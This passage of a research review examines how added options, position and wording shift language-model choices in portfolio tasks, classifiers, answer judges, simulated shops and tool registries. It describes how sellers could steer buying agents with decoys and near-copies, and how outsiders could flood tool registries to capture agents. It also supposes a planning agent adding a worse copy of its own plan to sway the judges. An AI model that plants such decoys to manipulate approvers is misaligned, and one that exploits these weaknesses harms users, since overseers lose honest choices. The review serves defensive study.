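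A model that picked at random would score 1, because nothing could move its odds, so a high score does not necessarily show good judgement. Llama 3.1 8B comes close to picking at random, since an extra percentage point of return hardly changes its probabilities. Relative to how strongly each model responds to returns, the third portfolio shifted Llama's choices more than Gemma 4's. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern when they trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but to express it with different strengths. Each copy expressed it twice as strongly as the one before, and the IIA score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

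### Why most choices survive

A shift reverses a model's preference only if it favors the option the model initially liked less and is larger than the initial gap. In a related set of two-option menus, the seven models with public weights had an average gap of 6.1 nats when one portfolio dominated the other. The average was 4.2 nats when the model had to trade return against risk, and 1.8 nats when Buchanan and Foster had chosen portfolios that the model found about equally attractive.

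Suppose a model prefers one of two portfolios by 4.2 nats, which means choosing it 98.5% of the time. Among choices of either original portfolio, a shift of 1.7 nats against the preferred one lowers its share to about 92%. If the model had preferred it by just 0.5 nats, the same shift would lower its share from 62% to 23%.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the third portfolio reversed a choice. Their closest evidence comes from swapping the letters of two portfolios. The models with public weights chose the same letter both times in none of 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated, in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off, and in 42% of comparisons between closely matched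 portfolios.

The test also can't show who would benefit from the shifts. Both of the original portfolios dominated the third, so neither was a target or a competitor as in a decoy experiment. And because the score uses the absolute size of each shift, it falls whether the odds on a menu move towards the first portfolio or the second. In the hiring experiments, by contrast, Valkanova and Yordanov took the direction of each effect into account when averaging, and a candidate whom both others dominated made little difference. The two results are compatible if a dominated third option changes the odds on each menu but favours neither of the other options overall.

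### Does position bias cause the violations?

When shown two identical portfolios, most of the twelve models almost always picked the same letter. This is harmless in itself, because the user gets the same portfolio either way. But Buchanan and Foster suggest that this sensitivity to position also makes a model's odds less stable when options are added. They report that the two scores are strongly correlated, and point to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, which did badly on both.

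The full table gives this less support, since the correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored zero with identical portfolios but 0.80 on IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80 with identical portfolios and only 0.33 on IIA. A model that expresses every preference strongly will tend to score worse on both tests, which could account for some of the correlation.

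Training gives clearer evidence that position bias and sensitivity to a third option are at least partly separate problems. Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to match a chosen attitude to risk. Afterwards it had almost no position bias on two-option menus, scoring 0.997 for equal treatment of identical portfolios, but its IIA score was still only 0.59. Including training examples that penalised changes in the odds when a dominated portfolio was added to the menu raised the IIA score to 0.80.

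Position could still affect the results after averaging over orders, for example if a model keeps the first option it reads until it meets a clearly better one, as GPT-4 may have done in the hiring tests. Consistent with this, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models choose from large sets of candidates and found that the later the correct answer appeared, the less often it overturned the preference a model had formed from earlier candidates.

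Reasoning does not reliably remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves before choosing, and the advantage an option gained from its position grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats, while in Qwen 3 8B it switched from the first option to the second. The models' preferences also became stronger, but not enough to offset the increase in position bias. They did not repeat the test with a dominated third portfolio, so the effect of reasoning on IIA violations is still unknown.

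### A classifier with up to 255 options

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial decision model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. In most calls, Jev matched a customer's message to one of 77 banking requests or one of 150 general ones. In a smaller control set, it sorted news articles into four topics.

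For each text, they compared the correct label with the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability, then added a third label. They measured shifts on the 647 texts where both original labels had received at least 5%. The table gives the typical size of the shift for the banking and general requests, then its average direction, with positive numbers favouring the correct label. The last column shows how often the most probable label changed across all the banking texts.

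| Added label | Typical shift, banking / general | Average direction | Top label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

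Chance variation between identical calls was 0.15 to 0.17 nats in the same comparisons, and the researchers had already subtracted it. Two identical calls gave different top labels about 1% of the time.

On the banking texts, the unrelated topics took about 0.1% of the probability on average, yet they shifted the odds by 0.2 nats. Because the topics took so little, one original label or another must have gained probability on many individual texts, which breaks regularity. Rajput and colleagues did not test this and leave regularity to future work. They also did not check whether the same label gained across many texts, as someone trying to promote it would need.

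On average, a label resembling the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which suggests a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have made the wrong answer more likely. Decoys had the opposite effect in the hiring tests, but the tasks differ. A message about a lost card has a correct label, and a similar wrong label is not a version of the correct one that scores lower on every attribute. Rajput and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of what Jev would do with two good options and a dominated one.

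An added label had more influence when it was listed first than when it was listed last. The average shift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats for a label similar to the wrong answer, and from 0.36 to 0.57 nats for a paraphrase. Giving every label a neutral name and moving its meaning into a description did not reduce the effect, so the effect does not depend on the names alone.

### The clone test

A paraphrase is close to a *clone*, a duplicate of an option already on the menu. Two theories of choice predict different effects from adding a clone of the wrong label. Under Luce's formula, the clone has its own strength, so it takes probability from both original labels in proportion to their shares. Under elimination by aspects, a chooser picks a feature at random and discards the options that lack it. The clone shares every relevant feature with the wrong label, so the two split that label's share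 and the correct label's probability does not change.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's formula predicts | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label lost very little probability, much as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability given to the two wrong labels, rather than half. Jev seems to treat a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original. On a quarter of the texts, it gave the paraphrase more probability than the original wording.

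On average, adding the paraphrase did not increase the share of either original option, so these figures show no violation of regularity. They do show how an outsider could weaken a competitor by adding a near-copy of it. The copied option lost almost a third of its share, while the other original option's share barely changed.

### Longer lists

The shifts in odds grew steadily as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list. Unrelated labels typically moved the odds by 0.26 nats on a list of 4, 0.68 on a list of 32 and 1.02 on a list of 255. Labels from the same field moved them somewhat less, by 0.80 nats on the list of 255. On the list of 255, the unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, but on average they moved the odds 0.31 nats against the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

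Extra text alone did not have this effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.1 percentage points. Jev apparently processes the options within a question together but each question separately.

Two small models that the researchers ran themselves help explain the shifts. Kev-4B scores each option separately and converts the scores into probabilities, so it should come close to Luce's formula. The other model, a 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 3.5, had the whole list in its prompt. The accuracy figures below are for difficult texts only.

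| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen 3.5 4B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added label | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated | 58% | 63% | 50% |

Kev-4B's odds hardly moved, which supports the idea that reading options together causes the shifts. Most AI agents are more like the Qwen set-up, because they read the menu as part of their prompt. But this Qwen model did little better than chance with two options, so a more capable model's odds might shift much less.

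Satisfying IIA also reduced Kev-4B's accuracy on longer lists. It was the most accurate of the three with two options but lost the most accuracy as the list grew, because every irrelevant label took a small share of the probability. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also made its scores stable, but somewhat less accurate.

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model of the same type as Jev, with menus of up to 12 options. In both the released version and a fine-tuned one, adding options increased the correct answer's lead over a fixed wrong one. In the raw scores, this lead grew by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the menu doubled in length. The larger figures come from the fine-tuned version, which divides its scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so its actual log-odds moved by 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

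Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the correct answer with each rival separately. They expected Laya to choose correctly from the full list if the correct answer won every comparison. This rule predicted Laya's accuracy on full lists of 12 or 24 options to within 4.7 percentage points, so, as with the portfolios, adding options changed the ranking much less than the odds. The rule was less reliable for individual answers. In 22% to 38% of the errors on full lists, the correct answer had beaten every rival one to one.

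The released version of Laya has another built-in source of menu dependence. It divides its scores by a temperature that falls as the list grows, from 1.76 with three to five options to 1.00 with six to ten. Suppose that on a list of five, one option has a 70% chance of being chosen, a rival has 30% and the rest have almost none. Adding a sixth option that Laya would never choose raises the leader to 82%, even if every raw score stays the same. This is the kind of regularity violation that noise dependent on menu length produces, and it helps whichever option was already ahead.

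### Judging candidate answers

Many AI systems generate several answers to a question and have a language model, the *judge*, pick the best, so the judge's menu consists of whole texts instead of short labels or pairs of numbers. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), an early test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), had five models rank the four possible answers to 1,140 exam questions, then rank the remaining three after one was removed. On a scale where 100 means that the remaining answers kept their order, removing a wrong answer gave average scores between 65 and 81. GPT-4o was the most stable. Some of this instability may come from the order of the answers, because removing one changes the positions of the others and all five models were sensitive to position.

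In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) kept the order of two answers fixed, replaced only the third, and recorded how often the judge reversed its preference between the first two.

| Judge | Replaced answer comes last | Replaced answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

As with Jev, the extra option had more influence at the top of the list. The replacement could be better or worse than either of the other answers, so these reversals are not decoy effects. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report how often the judges reversed themselves when nothing changed. But the difference between the two columns suggests that a generator has more influence over how the judge ranks the other answers if it can put an answer at the top of the list.

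Swapping the order of two answers can affect a model's choice more than replacing a third answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers changed places. The judges must often have chosen by position, because random indecision can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks a given answer with probability q each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

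Even menus of two can reveal violations of Luce's formula, which requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models break this requirement more often than noise would explain, even with a fixed prompt and a fixed order.

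The paper wrongly describes the requirement as a property of all random utility models. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The choices still follow a fixed distribution of rankings, so regularity holds. The findings count against Luce's formula and similar models with a single scale of values, but they don't show that adding an option could raise another's share.

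To separate the effect of a menu from the difficulty of the question, researchers also have to add or remove an answer while keeping the question the same. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that judges ranked correct answers above wrong ones less reliably on questions for which few of the generated answers were correct, even when the judge saw the same proportion of correct answers. A judge that does badly on a menu full of poor answers may therefore do so because the question is hard.

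### Choosing among plans

No published experiment appears to have added a dominated plan to the plans an agent is considering. The nearest work is on candidate solutions. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), a model generates eight solutions to a problem and chooses between them in a knockout tournament. Several judges compare each pair, each on one aspect such as logical soundness, and the solution with more votes goes through. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, its vote goes to one of the solutions at random. Of the four selection methods tested, this one did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The tasks included finding the best next move in a chess game.

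A decoy can affect which solution survives a tournament, even though each match compares only two solutions, with no third present to distort the comparison. Suppose plans A and B each win half their matches against each other. Plan C is a slightly worse version of A that always loses to A but beats B half the time. With three plans, two meet in the first round and the third goes straight to the final.

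| Plan that skips the first round | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 58% | 33% | 8% |

Adding C raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 58%, which violates regularity even though each comparison depends only on the options being compared. C helps A because it sometimes eliminates B but never beats A. A planning agent could therefore improve its preferred plan's chances by entering a slightly worse copy of it. The decoy would have no effect if the judges were completely consistent, so that the better plan always won and no preferences formed a cycle.

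Guan and Du did not test this manipulation, and their solutions all come from a model that is trying to solve the problem. An agent that writes plans for another agent to approve could have other aims. Real plans might be harder to manipulate than this example suggests, because dominance is difficult to see in long texts. It would be easier to see in a menu that summarises each plan by its cost and chance of failure.

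### Turning a shift into a gain

To promote an option, an outsider has to know which way the odds will move. Adding a similar label typically shifted Jev's odds by about 0.3 nats, enough to take an even choice to 57%, but the shifts went in different directions on different texts and partly cancelled out. Adding a label similar to the competitor moved the odds in the intended direction by only 0.10 nats on average, which takes an even choice to 52.5%.

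An outsider who can query the model might do better by testing many options and keeping the best. If the shifts were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the best of twenty options would raise the log odds by about 0.56 nats on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to 64%. The gain would last only if an option that helped on one request also helped on others. The small average effect of unrelated labels on Jev suggests that the direction of the shift often depends on the particular text, but nobody seems to have searched for options that work consistently.

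The effect of an added option also depends on how the agent uses its probabilities. Many systems take the most probable option instead of drawing one at random. Suppose the competitor has 55% and the target 45%, so the agent always takes the competitor. Somebody then adds a near-copy of the competitor, which takes a third of the competitor's probability, roughly as the paraphrases did with Jev. The competitor now has 37%, its copy 18% and the target 45%. The target's probability hasn't risen, so regularity holds, but the agent now takes the target every time. With such an agent, splitting the competitor's support can be as useful to whoever controls the menu as a decoy effect. Both require the two options to be close to start with.

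A shift in the odds can be useful to whoever controls the menu even if the ranking stays the same. Rajput and colleagues note that companies decide what happens next by comparing Jev's probabilities with fixed thresholds. Suppose an agent buys a product automatically when its probability exceeds 80% and otherwise asks the user. If an added option raises the log-odds of a product at 78% by 0.3 nats, its probability rises to about 83%, and the agent buys it without asking.

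## Simulated shops: what buying agents do when sellers and platforms set the menu

To study how AI agents buy things, researchers have built mock shops and control every listing in them. The agent browses product pages with brands, prices, ratings and reviews, which is closer to a real purchase than a prompt with two candidates and a few numbers. The experiments described here changed things such as the order, prices and descriptions of the products, but none added a decoy listing. A decoy's effect depends on whether agents notice that one product is worse than another and on how often they are close to undecided, and the experiments still give evidence on both.

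### Identical products at different prices

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop called ACES, which uses real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent sees a page with eight products in two rows of four. Its instructions are to choose something that would suit a typical person, explain why, and put one product in the basket.

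In one set of tests, the eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. That listing dominated the other seven, so choosing any of them was a mistake. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model made this mistake. An agent choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 stars higher |
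|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated product four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, even though it almost never missed a 1% discount.

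Overpaying by 1% costs the user little. The mistakes matter more because an agent that can't tell a decoy from the target will treat the decoy as a copy, and a copy tends to take sales from the option it resembles. A seller therefore needs a decoy that the agent can recognize as worse. For GPT-4o, a rating 0.1 stars lower would often not have been enough.

Allouah and colleagues also read the models' explanations for their mistakes. Some models had treated all eight products as identical. Others had noticed the best listing and passed it over, sometimes because they preferred the "most common price point". That reason depends on the menu, because anyone who adds listings at one price makes that price more common. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the choice, but an experimenter could easily test whether it is.

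### The best place on the page

In the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a version of Luce's formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a product's utility. The table shows how often their estimates imply an agent would choose each position on the page if all eight products were identical. Without position bias, each position would be chosen 12.5% of the time.

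| Model | Best place | Share | Worst place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its log-odds of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.2 nats, enough to raise its chance from 50% to 77% in a choice between two products. The gain was 1.0 nats with GPT-4.1 and 0.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Platforms control both position and labels, so they can shift an agent's choices without adding or removing products.

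The position effects remained when the agent received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce them. But they changed between versions of the same model. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top one, and the products' shares also shifted. In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Allouah and colleagues call the agents' preferences unstable. A seller who finds a decoy that sways one version of a model may have to start again after an update.

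ACES left out reasoning models because they respond slowly. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, report that position affects the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. In Buchanan and Foster's work with investment portfolios, by contrast, reasoning strengthened position bias in four small models.

The formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted cannot reveal a decoy effect, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It also fits badly when products are very similar. Using Claude Sonnet 4's estimated sensitivity to price, the formula predicts that a listing 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones would get 12.7% of choices, barely more than an equal share of 12.5%. In the test with identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper listing 99.5% of the time.

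The likely reason is that near-identical products are easy to compare, whereas weighing a lower price against a better-known brand is hard. A decoy creates this situation by resembling the target. The agent can easily see which of those two is better, but choosing between the target and the competitor is still hard.

The published ACES data could provide an indirect test. Prices and ratings varied at random across all eight products, so a researcher could check whether the odds that an agent picks one product over another change when a third gets worse.

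### Small differences and near-binary choices

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a program that edits web pages before an agent sees them. They opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked 17 models to put the better product in the basket. In some trials they added a sentence to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!"

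The original 50 pairs had similar prices and ratings. A second set of pairs had equal ratings, and in a third condition the researchers also made the prices of those pairs equal. They report each effect as the difference in choice probability between the two products, so an effect of 50 percentage points means a 75% to 25% split.

In the original pairs, having the higher rating gave an advantage of 62 points with GPT-5 and 78 with o3, while being cheaper gave 25 and 15. When the ratings were equal, the advantage of being cheaper rose to 76 points with GPT-5 and 83 with o3. For 30 people who judged the original pairs, the effects were 5 points for rating and 9 for price, neither statistically significant.

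Which product had the advantage mattered much more than the size of the advantage. Once one product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further added little to its chance of being chosen. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents compare ratings first, then look at price if the ratings don't settle the choice.

Product order and added sentences influenced the agent's choice most when the two products had equal ratings and prices. The table compares these pairs with the original ones. Negative numbers mean that the agent favoured the product it saw first.

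| Model | Added sentence, original | Added sentence, matched | Seen second, original | Seen second, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 | 9 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 56 | 2 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 62 | 10 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 | −17 | 5 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 | −13 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 10 | −5 | 13 |

The matched pairs contained different products from the original ones, which could account for some of the change, but the added sentence had more influence on all six models when the products were closely matched. The same is probably true of decoys, because they also work best when the agent is nearly indifferent between the options. An agent that decides by small differences will seldom be nearly indifferent, since two real products rarely have exactly the same rating and price. Instructions from the user further reduce the room for steering. When Cherep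 and colleagues told agents that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mostly by price.

Whether decoys can sway a near-binary agent depends on how it chooses among three or more products. If it picks the highest-rated product and uses price only to break ties, a dominated product can't change its choice. An agent that counts how many rivals each product beats on each attribute also ignores the size of the differences, but a few decoys can reverse its choice even if it gives rating the most weight.

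Cherep and colleagues ran a small check with 20 sets of three products. The highest-rated product had an advantage of 74 to 98 points, which fits a strict hierarchy. But they didn't show agents the same pairs with and without the third product, so the check can't rule out counting.

### When every rival makes the same claim

A small advantage can also sharply change which product models choose from a longer menu. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the products had identical specifications, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had the smallest advantage tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients, the models recommended it 64% to 80% of the time. Larger advantages added little. The models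 seem to have used the brand name mainly to break ties.

The same study contains the clearest evidence of menu dependence in these shops, although Chu and Hou don't present it as such. They kept the specifications identical and gave some of the invented brands descriptions that claimed clinical evidence. The well-known brand always had a neutral description.

| Invented brands making the claim | Well-known brand's share |
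|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

Suppose each product's appeal depended only on its own description. In the first row, rivals with plain descriptions never beat the well-known brand, so in the second row the brand would lose only to the one rival that makes the claim. It beats that rival about 20% of the time. Giving the claim to the other eight rivals doesn't change the first one's appeal, so the well-known brand should still win at most about 20% of the time, but it won 93.8% of the time when all nine rivals made the claim.

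No random utility model with a fixed utility for each description can produce these figures. The claim apparently helped a product only while it stood out, and when every product made it, the models again favored the familiar brand. The experiment kept the same ten products, so it didn't directly test regularity. But the result suggests that adding products might change the choice. If a competitor stood out by citing a clinical trial, a well-known brand could make that claim less distinctive by adding several products that truthfully cite trials of their own. This could work even if the added products weren't dominated and the agent never chose them. Chu and Hou didn't test this, and the claims in their experiment were fabricated.

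### What a sentence is worth in money

Choice rates cannot go above 100%, so they may not show how strong an influence is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) avoid this problem in *A Cue's Hidden Price* by measuring influence in money. They show a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence to one description. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chooses it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. Each product gets the sentence equally often and appears first equally often.

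The audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models. Six sentences or framings each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so choice rates alone would make them look equally strong. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

The weakest of the six sentences had already lost its majority at the smallest premium tested, 2%. It could break a tie but couldn't outweigh even a small difference in price. This fits the hierarchy that Cherep and colleagues describe, in which some sentences rank below price and others compete with it.

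Some of the sentences may be useful to a buyer. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence that it is good. One comparison rules out a difference in information by giving both products the same fact in different words. One description says that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other says that one in ten returns it. If the first product costs more, it is dominated, and a model that chooses it spends more of the user's money because of the wording alone. Buecheler and colleagues found that this framing produced one of the largest price premiums, even though at equal prices it won fewer choices than a sentence saying that only a few items were left.

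Because the researchers alternate the order of the two products, a model that always picks the first one will choose each half the time and look undecided at every price. They excluded Llama 3.1 8B from comparisons between models because it chose mainly by position. They also tested Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities, which resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims of popularity.

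The effect of decoys needs the same kind of measurement. The hiring tests by Valkanova and Yordanov used evenly matched candidates, so they can't show whether a decoy would outweigh a real difference or only break a tie. An experimenter could find the highest price at which the model still chose the target as often as the competitor, first without the decoy and then with it. The decoy's price would have to rise with the target's so that the target still dominated it. The difference between the two target prices would be the most the seller could add because of the decoy while the model still chose the target as often as the competitor.

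### A simulation with an assumed decoy effect

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers who learn by trial and error how to profit from a biased shopping agent. The platform controls the ranking and badges, and the sellers control their descriptions and bids for prominence. When both sides learn, without ever communicating, consumer surplus (measured as a product's quality minus its price) falls by 37% compared with a market that ranks products by quality.

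The buying agent is a formula, not a language model. It adds up quality, price and a set of biases, then chooses by softmax. When the platform switches on the "decoy", the formula adds 0.4 to the utility of the highest bidder's product, but no decoy product joins the six on the menu. If two products were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, this would raise the favored one's chance from 50% to about 60%. Affonso cites human studies and the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues for the 0.4 and calls it conservative, but the language model results in that experiment were mixed, with some negative scores.

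The simulated decoy barely changed consumer harm. With every other bias switched off, harm was −0.5% without the decoy and −0.7% with it, both slight benefits to consumers. Across all eight combinations of the other biases, the decoy changed harm by at most about one percentage point in either direction.

That doesn't mean real decoys are harmless, because the simulation gave its decoy little influence compared with first place, which added 1.3 to a product's score, or a badge, which added 1.2. The large effect of position also comes partly from these inputs. When placement and badges are equal, the formula puts the best product only about 0.05 nats ahead of the worst, whereas in ACES an extra 0.1 stars was worth 0.5 to 0.8 nats. An agent that gives quality so little weight will mostly buy whatever the platform puts first. The simulation shows how two parties might learn to exploit the same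 weakness without an agreement, but how much harm it predicts depends heavily on the assumed numbers.

### Adding products to the shop

The table lists what each study varied. The number of products stayed the same within each comparison, so none of these studies can test regularity.

| Study | Products on the menu | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | 8 | Place, price, rating, reviews, badges, descriptions |
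| Cherep and colleagues | 2, with 3 in a small check | Order, price, an added sentence |
| Chu and Hou | 10 | Specifications and descriptions |
| Buecheler and colleagues | 2 | Order, price, an added sentence |
| Affonso | 6, with a formula as the buyer | Ranking, badges, descriptions, bids |

Researchers could run the missing experiment in ACES with few changes. Every menu would include the same seven products, and the eighth place would hold a decoy for one of two leading products, a decoy for the other, or nothing. Comparing the two decoys would cancel out any effect of filling the empty place. Allouah and colleagues used 1,000 trials per category to estimate market shares. With that many trials for each menu, a product chosen 25% of the time would have to gain about four percentage points for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

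*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a platform sets the menu by choosing which two of three products to host. An AI agent that buys directly can see all three and always picks the best one for the user, so the model rules out decoy effects on the agent by assumption.

In another version, an AI assistant shows the user the two best products and lets them choose. People in this model give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, so the shortlist affects what they buy. Suppose a shopper used to see a premium product beside a basic one and chose the premium one. The assistant now shows the premium product beside a mid-range one, and both are good value. The price difference stands out more than the quality difference, so the shopper switches to the mid-range product. Guo and colleagues show that the shopper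 can end up worse off even though the premium product has become cheaper and the assistant ranked it first.

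## Tool registries: what happens when outsiders add tools

The retrieval step usually converts the user's request and every tool's description into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It puts the tools closest to the request on the agent's slate, and a language model then picks one based on their names, descriptions and input formats.

The retrieval step compares texts and doesn't check whether a tool works, so anyone who can publish a tool can change the menu for other people's requests. Publishing in the official Model Context Protocol registry requires little more than a free account or a cheap web domain. According to *ToolFlood*, the same is true of OpenAI's GPT Store and three independent directories. By default, none of the five verifies publishers' identities, limits how many tools a publisher can add, or reviews listings in advance.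 They usually deal with abuse only after an agent has used the tool.

### How LLMCert-T works

LLMCert-T, a test by Yeon and colleagues, measures how often an agent still picks a suitable tool when outsiders keep adding listings. The standard version uses 300 tools from a public benchmark and slates of ten tools. Each trial starts with one user request and lasts up to ten rounds. In each round, a language model writes five new listings, which replace the previous five. After the first round, the model also receives the agent's previous choice, so it can adapt the new listings. The agent passes the trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round.

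The four models that chose the tools were small and open-weight, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Before anyone added listings, they chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time.

After 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues calculate a *Clopper-Pearson upper bound*, the highest pass rate still reasonably consistent with the results. If an agent passes 180 of the trials, the bound is about 20%. At that true pass rate, the chance of 180 or fewer passes is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. A bound calculated this way falls below the true pass rate in at most 5% of experiments.

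The bound is an upper limit on the agent's pass rate. A bound of 0.20 is strong evidence that the agent usually fails the test, but a high bound doesn't show that it usually passes. An agent that passed five of only ten trials would get a bound of 0.78. The bound also applies only to listings written in the same way, and a more skilful attacker might do more damage.

The table gives the bounds for Llama 3.1 8B. With no added listings, its bound was 0.81.

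| What the added listings were like | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, but unable to do the job | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Near-copies of the tool the agent had chosen | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Asking for more access than the user has | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Written to make the agent refuse the request | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Meant for a related but different task | not reported | 0.75 |

One mistake in ten rounds fails the trial, so the ten-round figures exaggerate how often the agent chooses badly. In a smaller one-round test, five persuasive listings cut the share of suitable choices from 77% to 48%. If the rounds were independent, an agent with a 48% chance of choosing suitably in each would almost never pass all ten. Llama passed about 18% of the ten-round trials, so it must be easier to sway on some requests than on others. Repetition alone doesn't explain the low figures, because tools meant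 for a related task left the bound at 0.75 even after ten rounds.

### Capture and displacement in LLMCert-T

The persuasive listings worked largely by capture, drawing the agent away from a suitable tool that was on the slate. Yeon and colleagues showed this by replacing the slate's lowest-ranked entry with the benchmark's reference tool whenever no suitable tool was present. Without added listings, the agent then chose a suitable tool 95% of the time. With persuasive listings, the ten-round bound was only 0.43, so in most trials the agent at some point passed over a suitable tool. The bound still fell to 0.39 when attackers added one listing at a time instead of five.

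The near-copies were meant to push the right tool off the slate, and they did so in 21% of trials after one round and in 89% within ten. The 89% is hard to reconcile with the limit of five listings. Five additions can lower a tool's rank by at most five places, so a tool that the retrieval step originally ranked in its top five should always stay on a slate of ten. Extra rounds don't change this, because the request stays the same throughout a trial. Either the right tool originally ranked sixth or lower for almost nine requests in ten, or listings from earlier rounds sometimes stayed in the pool.

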